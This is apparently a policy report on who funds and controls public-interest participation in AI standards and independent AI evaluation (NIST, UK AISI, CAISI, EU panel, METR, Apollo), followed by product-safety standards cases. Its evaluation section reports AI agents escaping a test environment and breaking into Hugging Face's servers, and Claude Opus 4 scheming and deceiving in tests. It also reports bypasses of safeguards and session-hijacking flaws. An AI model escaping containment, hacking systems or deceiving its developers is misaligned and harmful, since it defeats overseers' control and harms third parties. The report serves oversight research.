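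Some non-profits may have benefited from consortium membership mainly because it introduced them to CAISI. By March 2026, CAISI had agreements with METR, RAND and SecureBio separate from the consortium's, according to NIST slides (2026). Such agreements can give CAISI access to private benchmarks, which a non-profit can offer only if it already has specialist staff. Consumer groups rarely have anything comparable to offer.

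### What members may say in public

The 2026 agreement limits what members may say publicly about the consortium to a single prescribed statement. The statement names the member as a collaborator, describes the consortium's aims, and adds that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service. NIST will take "appropriate action" against members who make other public statements about the consortium. Members may share social media posts about the consortium only if NIST published the original.

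NIST also says members planning an opinion piece should send the draft to the consortium's staff, who will have the public affairs office review and clear it. NIST's FAQs don't specify whether this applies only to articles about the consortium, or what happens if NIST refuses to clear a draft.

NIST has not explained these rules, but judging by the prescribed statement, one likely reason is to stop companies from presenting membership as an endorsement. This is a real risk, since one firm described itself in a first-phase statement as the only paediatric mental health company in the consortium. NIST may also want to protect information that members share in confidence and avoid association with the opinions of almost 300 organisations. A fixed sentence is simple to enforce because staff don't have to judge each press release.

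The rules barely affect an advertiser, but they restrict central parts of an advocacy group's work. If a task group dropped a proposal to test hiring systems for bias, a member that objected could not tell the press, or explain to its donors what their money had achieved. Under a broad reading of the clearance process, it would have to show NIST an article criticising NIST. In Europe, ETUC and ECOS criticise the standards system openly, although both have to keep working drafts confidential.

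On a narrower reading, the agreement restricts only statements about the consortium and leaves members free to criticise AI policy or NIST's published drafts, which would be reasonable. NIST could settle this by stating in the agreement that members may criticise published drafts and don't need clearance for articles on other subjects. It could also let members describe their own proposals once a task group has finished its work. Until then, a group that depends on public campaigning has a good reason to stay outside, especially since it can comment on NIST's draft standards without joining.

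### How a zero draft becomes a standard

In March 2025, NIST launched a project to write "zero drafts," its term for proposed standards written before any standards committee starts work. NIST wanted to speed up AI standards and bring in people who don't usually take part. After consulting on four topics, it chose two: documentation of datasets and models, and testing and evaluation. The documentation draft is further along. NIST published an outline in September 2025 and the full text, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July 2026.

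When the draft is complete, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes it as a project and SC 42 accepts, the normal international standards process begins. NIST will then be "just one voice among many" and doesn't expect to maintain the text itself. The final standard would be voluntary.

A non-profit can try to change the text by suggesting topics, responding to the outline, and then commenting on the full draft before NIST's deadline of 16 September 2026. It can also host a listening session, where NIST hears from several organisations at once. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the consortium as one of four sources of input, alongside emails, listening sessions and a working group on standards coordination. Once NIST submits the draft, changing it becomes harder and more expensive, because INCITS charges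 its members fees and SC 42's national members make the final decisions.

Experts can take part in the early stage with unusually little time and expense. They can email comments to NIST without membership, travel or a contract, and NIST encourages them to supply replacement wording. Because JTC 21 borrows heavily from SC 42, a sentence that survives the whole process might reach a European standard. The chance is small for any one sentence, but commenting takes an expert a few days, compared with years in a European working group.

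Comments on zero drafts also become part of the public record, so researchers can compare what an organisation requested with what NIST wrote. This comparison is not possible for the work of the consortium's task groups or JTC 21.

### What the comments on documentation changed

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, and BSA, the software industry's trade association, commented on the documentation outline. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT mainly asked NIST to cover entire AI systems. The outline covered datasets and models separately, but CDT argued that many of the most serious risks come from how components interact. If NIST would not include entire systems, CDT wanted it to acknowledge their importance and commit to covering them later.

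The July 2026 draft still excludes whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz leave them to "future work", explaining that documentation practices for such systems are less mature. CDT had reported finding several research frameworks for documenting systems, but the draft refers to a "dearth of literature". NIST turned down the main request and at most partly met the fallback. However, the consortium's AI Documentation Cards group plans to write templates for whole systems. Members could pursue CDT's point there, though in private and under the limits on public statements.

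CDT may have had more success on governance, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation follows when it builds a model. It had objected that the outline gave governance a minimal section and labelled it out of scope. In the 2026 draft, governance has its own entry in both templates, and NIST recommends completing it. It is the only recommended entry for models, and the entries on training and evaluation are optional. The draft doesn't attribute changes to anyone, though, and other commenters may have asked for this one too.

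The draft also includes much of what industry asked for. BSA (2025) requested a tiered approach to documentation and protection for proprietary information. Under the draft, providers should omit proprietary information from public documents and give customers and regulators fuller documentation than the public. Here too, NIST may have had reasons other than industry's comments, since the outline already dealt with trade-offs in transparency.

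The draft's main template for models has eight entries, and only the one identifying the model is compulsory, so a company could follow it without publishing anything about how it tested its model. But the draft allows any interested party to write a "profile", an add-on for a particular use that can make optional entries compulsory. A patients' organisation could write one for medical AI that requires test results. Nobody would have to adopt the profile, but a hospital could require its suppliers to follow it. For a non-profit with a few good technical staff, writing a profile may be a better use of time than submitting another round of comments.

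### Programmes that paid public participants

A 1975 law gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, wider powers to make rules for whole industries. It also allowed the FTC to pay lawyers' fees, expert witnesses and other costs for groups that took part in its rule-making. To qualify, a group had to represent an interest that would otherwise lack adequate representation, and be unable to afford to take part. The FTC could spend up to a million dollars a year, worth roughly six million today. No more than a quarter of this could go to participants whom the rule would regulate. In today's money, the limit is similar to the EU's annual budget for the four Annex III organisations, but it covered only one agency's proceedings.

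The programme ended because of a wider political fight. In the late 1970s the FTC proposed rules on subjects including used cars, funerals and television advertising to children. The affected industries complained to Congress that the agency was overreaching, and critics objected that it mostly funded groups that already agreed with its staff. In 1980 Congress restricted several of the FTC's powers, lowered the ceiling on the payments and reserved part of the money for small businesses. The agency stopped making payments soon afterwards, and in 1994 Congress repealed its authority to make them.

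The criticism about selection was partly fair, because an agency that picks which outsiders to fund will be tempted to choose allies. But the legal test itself made it likely that allies would be funded, because businesses could usually afford their own lawyers and the underrepresented groups were mostly consumers, who tended to support regulation. The effect of the payments is hard to judge, because Congress and the FTC weakened or abandoned some of the most ambitious proposals for political reasons.

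Other agencies that tried to pay participants without explicit permission from Congress faced legal problems. In 1981 a federal appeals court stopped the Food and Drug Administration's programme because it lacked that permission. Legislation would therefore be the safest basis for paying public-interest groups to comment on NIST's drafts, although NIST can already award research grants.

California's version has lasted since the 1980s. Consumer groups that take part in cases before the state's Public Utilities Commission, which sets energy prices, can claim their costs if they made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility pays and recovers the money from its customers. Payment therefore depends on influence rather than attendance, and neither StandICT nor the Annex III grants measure influence. But groups must pay their experts first and wait to be reimbursed, and a 2013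 state auditor's report criticised the commission for late decisions on claims.

Something similar could work for zero drafts. NIST could reimburse a non-profit whose proposed wording it adopted, using the public comments as evidence. The consortium would need better records before this could work there. Reimbursing only adopted wording would also favour commenters who ask for small, acceptable changes over those who oppose the whole approach. A modest advance payment would let poorer groups apply.

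### Support inside private standards bodies

Private organisations write most American standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits them, requires balanced committees. For safety standards, no single interest category may normally hold more than a third of the seats. This limit protects consumers from an industry majority more directly than anything in CEN or CENELEC, but it doesn't fund anyone's participation.

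Some bodies help with costs. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, reimburses most of the travel expenses of public officials who enforce its codes and sit on its committees. This costs much less than a salary and works because the officials' employers already pay for their time, but volunteers from consumer groups have no employer who does that.

Government staff can fill part of the gap. The Consumer Product Safety Commission sends its own engineers and injury specialists to private standards committees. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that these staff take a more active role, and since 2016 they have been able to vote and hold leadership posts on the committees with the agency's approval. They bring injury data that few consumer groups could collect, but they answer to the agency's leadership, whose priorities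 change with elections.

The important standards for the most advanced AI systems may come from elsewhere. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the administration may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for AI safety and security standards. ANSI's rule on balance would not apply to that organisation unless it sought ANSI accreditation. A non-profit could then spend two years on a zero draft, only for the leading AI companies to follow a different document that it had no right to comment on.

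### Placing experts in agencies

American foundations and scientific societies also pay for experts to work inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) began its policy fellowships in 1973 and places scientists in Congress and federal agencies, usually for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, does the same for specialists in AI and other emerging technologies. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also allows a university or eligible non-profit to lend an employee to an agency for up to two years, with a possible extension, and the two employers can share the salary.

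CAISI planned to bring in AI experts through federal hiring, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

A year of full-time work inside an agency is worth far more than a 19-day StandICT fellowship. An agency fellow can help choose topics, draft guidance and read every comment, whereas an outside group can only submit a comment. However, the fellow works for the agency and cannot represent consumers or workers against it. Conflict-of-interest rules may also bar experts on loan from working on matters that affect their home employer's finances.

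Funders can also gain influence this way. In 2023 *Politico* reported concerns that Horizon, which had received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, was placing people in Washington who shared its funder's focus on catastrophic AI risks. A funder with strong views can shape which fellows Horizon sends, even if they are independent of interested companies. Publishing each fellow's funder, host office and assignments would let others judge the funder's influence.

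There is little evidence on results. Evaluations of the AAAS programme have relied largely on surveys of fellows, alumni and their host offices. Surveys can show whether fellows stay in public service and whether their supervisors value them, but not whether a guideline would have been worse without a fellow's work. An agency could test this more directly by comparing drafts from before and after a fellow's work, with the fellow's proposals marked. NIST could do this for its zero drafts with little extra work, since it already publishes successive versions of them.

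## Who pays independent experts in AI evaluation

Independent evaluators of AI models need access as well as funding. An expert in a standards working group can read the whole draft and dispute any part of it, but an expert testing whether a model could plan a cyberattack has to use the model, preferably before its release and without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Only the developer can arrange that, and even when the evaluator is paid, the developer can refuse access, narrow the tests or try to keep the results private.

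Britain has a state institute to evaluate AI, and the United States has a small unit inside NIST. The EU relies on a panel of experts and outside contractors under the AI Act. Non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, mostly with donors' money. The table shows who controls the main elements of each arrangement.

| Evaluator | Money | Access to models | Questions | Publication |
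|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Developers, by voluntary agreement | The institute, within a remit set by ministers | The institute, which withholds sensitive results |
| CAISI (US) | Congress and the Commerce Department | Developers, by voluntary agreement | The government, with priority for national security | The government; CAISI stopped publishing in 2026 |
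| EU scientific panel and contractors | EU budget, and possibly fees from member states | The Commission can demand it by law | The AI Office; the panel can also raise alerts | Mainly the Commission, under confidentiality rules |
| METR | Donors, with small government contracts | Developers, by voluntary agreement | METR, within an agreed scope | METR, subject to redactions |
| Apollo Research | Foundation grants; it also markets a monitoring product | Developers, by voluntary agreement | Apollo, within an agreed scope | Apollo, subject to redactions |

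### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and taxpayers pay its staff. It says it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. The institute can therefore hire full-time specialists and keep them for years, which StandICT fellowships and Annex III grants don't allow organisations to do on a comparable scale.

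The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its access depends on developers' goodwill. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that, among the leading developers, only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Cooperation then improved, and by the end of that year the institute and its American counterpart had published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

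Ministers decide the institute's broad priorities. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Researchers who study discrimination by hiring software, for example, therefore cannot expect the institute to test for it, even if its staff are independent of the companies.

The institute also pays outside researchers. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers the same maximum, according to the UK government. That maximum is more than twenty times the largest StandICT fellowship. The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, offers up to £1 million per project plus computing resources. It has a budget of £27 million and chose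 60 projects from more than 800 applications in its first round, according to Granted AI, a website about research funding.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the Alignment Project's backers. If a grantee's salary comes partly from their contributions, the grantee is not fully independent. This matters less for research on general methods than for an assessment of one company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply up to £200 million in model credits for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, for which the Treasury has announced £100 million. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so it is separate from the institute's testing, but the credits give the government a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the institute examines.

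### CAISI and the White House

The American unit, CAISI, has an annual allocation of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In the autumn of 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements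 allow tests in classified facilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part.

This is better access than most outsiders get. An evaluator inside government can also study weapons risks that a charity could not lawfully or safely investigate, but the public has to take much of the work on trust. By August 2026, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. The Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head. Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months.

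The centre's independence from the White House is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

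A larger budget would allow more tests, but the public would not benefit if the results stayed inside government. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would put the federal AI security centre into law and authorise its funding. That would make the centre harder to abolish. Congress could also require it to publish its findings, with exceptions for dangerous details.

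Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a further, classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers are asked to provide the models it covers up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement and recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on AI developers. They would therefore be a good check on errors and industry influence, but a weaker one on the government. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the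 White House had finalised a related framework for voluntary testing in August but had not published it.

### The EU's scientific panel and contractors

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model and require its provider to give access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. The British and American bodies have no legal right of access. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

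Some of those experts can come from the scientific panel that Article 68 establishes. The Commission selects its members for their expertise in AI, their independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and their ability to work carefully and objectively. It must also ensure a fair gender and geographic balance. The implementing rules of March 2025 allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Members may not take instructions from anyone. Each must publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must manage potential conflicts.

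These conditions are much stricter than JTC 21's. They can be stricter because the panel helps enforce rules against companies and doesn't need their engineers. However, the independence test covers ties to AI providers but doesn't mention ties to firms that use AI or sell advice on complying with the Act.

The Act leaves members' pay to the implementing rules, but national authorities may have to pay fees when they call on the experts. Most members will presumably keep their main jobs, so the panel suits professors and retired specialists better than staff of a small charity, who would need their employer to give up some of their time. However, an AI safety researcher could qualify through published work.

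The panel can also raise questions that the Commission hasn't asked. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. But in both cases the Commission decides whether to act, so a panel that disagreed with it could do little more than record its concern.

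Contracts fill some of the gaps that part-time experts leave. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for about 9 million euros of technical assistance, divided by type of risk, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. METR has a contract to advise the office on methods for assessing loss of control, which provides a small part of METR's income. These contracts pay specialists properly for their time, but the AI Office chooses the questions they work on.

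Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also commit to using independent external evaluators for the riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the code doesn't require anyone else to pay. The code could therefore increase demand for evaluators considerably while making more of them dependent on developers for income.

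### METR and Apollo Research

METR, a non-profit based in California, studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. METR says its money comes from donors, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, so its staff are independent in the same sense as ETUC's or ANEC's. But AI companies give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which is valuable and which a developer could withdraw.

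METR has tightened its rules on donations. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation by or at the direction of employees of the leading AI companies. This removes an obvious conflict of interest but also excludes many rich people who care about AI safety.

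Donors can have conflicts of interest too. One of METR's supporters, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, relies largely on money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Tallinn is also a prominent critic of the race to build more powerful AI, so his stake doesn't make him an advocate for the company. But the conflict-of-interest rules for financial audits would probably disqualify a donor with such a stake. AI evaluation is particularly prone to this problem because a fairly small group of wealthy people took both the risks and the business prospects of AI seriously early on.

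Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them.

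METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and it could deal with some of them by keeping certain people off certain assessments. Its limited staff numbers are harder to fix. METR's website lists 25 technical staff outside its leadership. Six people at Anthropic are equal to about a quarter of that number, and METR has also agreed to work on two assessments at OpenAI. Gyges's strongest point is about authority. Anthropic's chief executive offered bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank supervisors have legal powers that the bank cannot cancel.

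#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave the six METR staff equipment, a workspace and access close to that of its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. It can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

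Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would not count as independent because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 and earns money helping clients adopt Anthropic's models.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar employee-level access on 12 September. OpenAI then published principles for outside assessors, which include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when an evaluator finds a security hole that others could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a conclusion about the company's conduct.

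On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo, which specialises in testing whether AI models deceive their developers, placed six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards during training, testing or internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

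The terms for Apollo, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are unusually detailed:

- Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess.
- OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
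- It can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The right to describe the limits is valuable because it lets readers distinguish an evaluator that found nothing from one that could not look. The rule on conversations protects OpenAI against a careless remark by someone who doesn't know the whole story. It also means that an employee's word may not be enough to get a problem they tell Apollo about into the report, particularly when the only written evidence is confidential.

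Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI had described the programme as a first phase, and it gives outsiders material they rarely saw before, such as unreleased models and training records. Still, a company that can change the scope after work has started has considerable influence over the result, even if it never edits the report.

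### Two tests of independence

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals became public on 1 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), and the three published an open letter a week later.

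The fired researchers and OpenAI give conflicting accounts. Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026, also an Associated Press report).

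Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, including against employees who work with outside evaluators. But the dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. Evaluators rely on staff to mention log files they didn't know to ask for, and staff will hesitate if they don't know which conversations could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing clear rules on what employees may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. The dismissals don't show that OpenAI restricted METR's report, which came out weeks earlier.

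The other case involved Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI. In late 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the project and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced a record score on the test that December. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. It added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and that Epoch was holding some back to check the scores.

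No evidence emerged that OpenAI had cheated, but the secrecy did damage by making a legitimate result look suspect. Epoch has since come to rely on much larger philanthropic gifts. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is more than twice what the American government allocates to CAISI in a year. The grant frees Epoch from developers' money but makes it dependent on a single large donor.

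### Whether evaluations have changed anything

The clearest changes concern safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. Together the flaws could let an attacker take over the session about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI made changes in response. The same month, Anthropic said that work by both bodies had exposed a general method of bypassing its safeguards, which led the company to restructure them instead of patching the single flaw.

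These accounts come from the developers, who have reason to show that cooperation works and might not publicise reports they ignored. But the accounts describe specific problems that an outsider found and the company then fixed. StandICT's impact reports mostly lack this kind of evidence.

There is less evidence on decisions to release a model. When Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even within the company. Anthropic published the advice and later released another version, saying it had largely fixed the problem. Apollo's finding may have contributed to the fix, but Anthropic's own staff had also found faults in the early version and would have kept training it anyway. There is no public case in which an outside evaluator's objection permanently stopped a release.

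Outside experts have also changed how AI developers test their models. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it asked METR, SecureBio and an independent researcher to criticise how it tested whether someone could retrain the models for dangerous purposes. OpenAI reported that it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It ran new experiments as a result.

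METR probably had its largest influence earlier, when it was called ARC Evals and developed the idea that companies should commit in advance to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in 2023 and thanked ARC Evals for its help, and other leading developers followed. METR had far less access then than it has now, but the companies were willing to adopt its idea. They kept the power to rewrite the policies, and several have done so.

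Developers could make this influence much easier to measure by publishing each evaluator's recommendations and what they did about them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A donor could then compare METR's record with Apollo's, and a government could see which kinds of advice companies routinely refuse. Apollo's right to publish the limits of its work at OpenAI is a partial step toward this, and its two reports will show how much an evaluator can disclose in a pilot the company controls.

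## What funded organisations have changed in product standards

Consumer, environmental and worker organisations were working in standards committees long before outside evaluators began testing AI models. ANEC has represented consumers in these committees since 1995, on products from toasters to children's clothes. The records of ANEC and the other funded organisations are the best available evidence of what such funding can achieve, though most of the evidence comes from the organisations themselves.

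### Measuring influence

The easiest measure of an organisation's influence on a standard is the share of its comments that the committee accepts. Commenters at a public enquiry propose wording on a form, and the committee adds its response to each comment. CEN and CENELEC don't publish these responses, so outsiders can't see which comments a committee accepted. ANEC does publish its own comments. Its *List of comments 2024* (2024) gives a date, a reference number and a position for each one, such as an objection on 8 January to a draft on football goals.

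Even a complete record could mislead. Suppose two organisations comment on an invented draft standard for cots, which allows gaps of up to 80 mm between the bars:

| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments sent | 40 | 5 |
| Comments accepted | 36 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 20% |
| Effect of the accepted comments | 30 corrections to the wording, and 6 changes to a warning label that the German delegation had already proposed | The largest permitted gap falls from 80 mm to 65 mm |

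Organisation A has by far the better rate, but manufacturers would have made the same cots without it. It could raise its rate further by dropping its four ambitious requests. Organisation B changed the product, but it may not deserve all the credit. Two national bodies might have made the same request, or the Commission might have warned that it would not cite a standard with 80 mm gaps. An evaluator would need to know who proposed the change first, who else supported it and whether anybody resisted.

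Comparing successive drafts helps separate important changes from trivial ones, but it doesn't show who caused them. Anyone can buy the enquiry draft and compare it with the published standard, but the earlier working drafts are confidential.

An organisation can also start or stop a project. In April 2024 a CEN committee on sports and playground equipment considered adding e-sports to its scope. ANEC (2024) objected, partly because it doubted that the committee had the expertise to deal with addiction, harassment and online gambling. Several national standards bodies also raised concerns, and the proposal failed. ANEC may have persuaded them, or they may have reached the same view independently.

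Ballots are even harder to interpret, because when an organisation wins a compromise before the vote, there is no lost or delayed ballot to count. CEN's *2025 Report to the European Commission* gives the number of Opinions it received, up 11% on 2024, and the number of technical bodies open to each organisation, from 58 for ETUC to 236 for ECOS. These figures measure activity rather than changes to standards. The report doesn't trace which clauses changed in the 15 drafts that received unfavourable Opinions, but an outside researcher could.

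Researchers have gone further in the United States, where federal agencies publish comments on proposed rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee compared what commenters asked of four agencies with the final rules. The agencies tended to move towards what business commenters wanted but not what others wanted. A similar study at CEN would need the committees' responses and someone to classify the comments by importance, preferably without knowing which ones had succeeded.

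### Household appliances

ANEC's best-documented case concerns EN 60335, the series of European safety standards for electrical appliances. Under a former clause, the standards did not generally cover unsupervised use by children or "infirm people", so a manufacturer could meet them without checking whether a blind person could tell that an oven was on.

ANEC argued that manufacturers could easily foresee children using appliances, and in 2003 it surveyed parents in five countries. Russell, ANEC's director-general, reported in the presentation *ANEC and the revision of the EN 60335 standards* that 66% of parents with children aged 4 to 13 said their children used at least one appliance. On average, children began to use toasters, grills, vacuum cleaners and microwaves before they were eight. A 2004 legal study identified a gap between the standards and the Low Voltage Directive, the EU's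 law on the safety of electrical equipment.

In 2006 the Commission asked CENELEC to review the series. A CENELEC working group on vulnerable users took up the task, and ANEC brought blind experts to its meetings. ANEC also commissioned studies of particular appliances, which listed hazards that the standards missed and suggested technical solutions. CENELEC adopted the main revisions between 2008 and 2011. Testers now have to check holes and gaps with a child-sized probe as well as an adult one. Switches must give feedback that users can feel, hear or see, and surfaces have lower temperature limits. Manufacturers must put safety information at the front of the instructions, in larger print.

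The text of the standards independently supports this account. After the revision, European instructions allowed children aged eight and over, and people with reduced abilities, to use an appliance under supervision or after instruction. The international standard, from which the European one derives, still said that the appliance was not intended for such people unless somebody supervised or instructed them. ANEC had an automatic place on the European committee but not on the international one. However, the Commission's request also applied only in Europe, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ANEC's committee work from that of the legal pressure. ANEC was responsible for some of that pressure, since its survey and legal study came before the request.

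ANEC's *Success stories* overstates the result when it says that everyone can now use ovens, toasters and many other appliances safely. Russell's own list of unfinished work includes lower surface temperatures and a smaller test finger to represent very young children. ANEC's *Technical studies* reports that authorities in some Member States also consider the temperature limits for toasters and grills too high. Russell estimates that the work has made more than 500 million appliances a year safer and more accessible. That figure counts products sold, and nobody has published a matching figure for injuries avoided.

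A later dispute in the same committee is better evidence of influence over industry. The committee had to decide when an appliance appeals to children and therefore needs extra protection. Industry participants often proposed the term "toy-like", which ANEC rejected because young children are also drawn to appliances that don't resemble toys. In 2019 the committee adopted criteria under which an appliance qualifies if its decoration or shape appeals to children, or if it has at least two of the following features: non-functional lights, sounds and movements. ANEC calls this its own breakthrough. Its account is one-sided, but it had opposed a specific position, and the committee adopted a broader one.

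### Gloves for hairdressers

Hairdressers have a high risk of skin disease because they work with water, dyes and bleach all day. In 2018 the sector's trade unions and employers concluded that no gloves on the market protected hairdressers well enough, according to *Social partners protecting the health of hairdressers* by UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions. UNI Europa says ETUC played a crucial role in coordinating the standard that followed.

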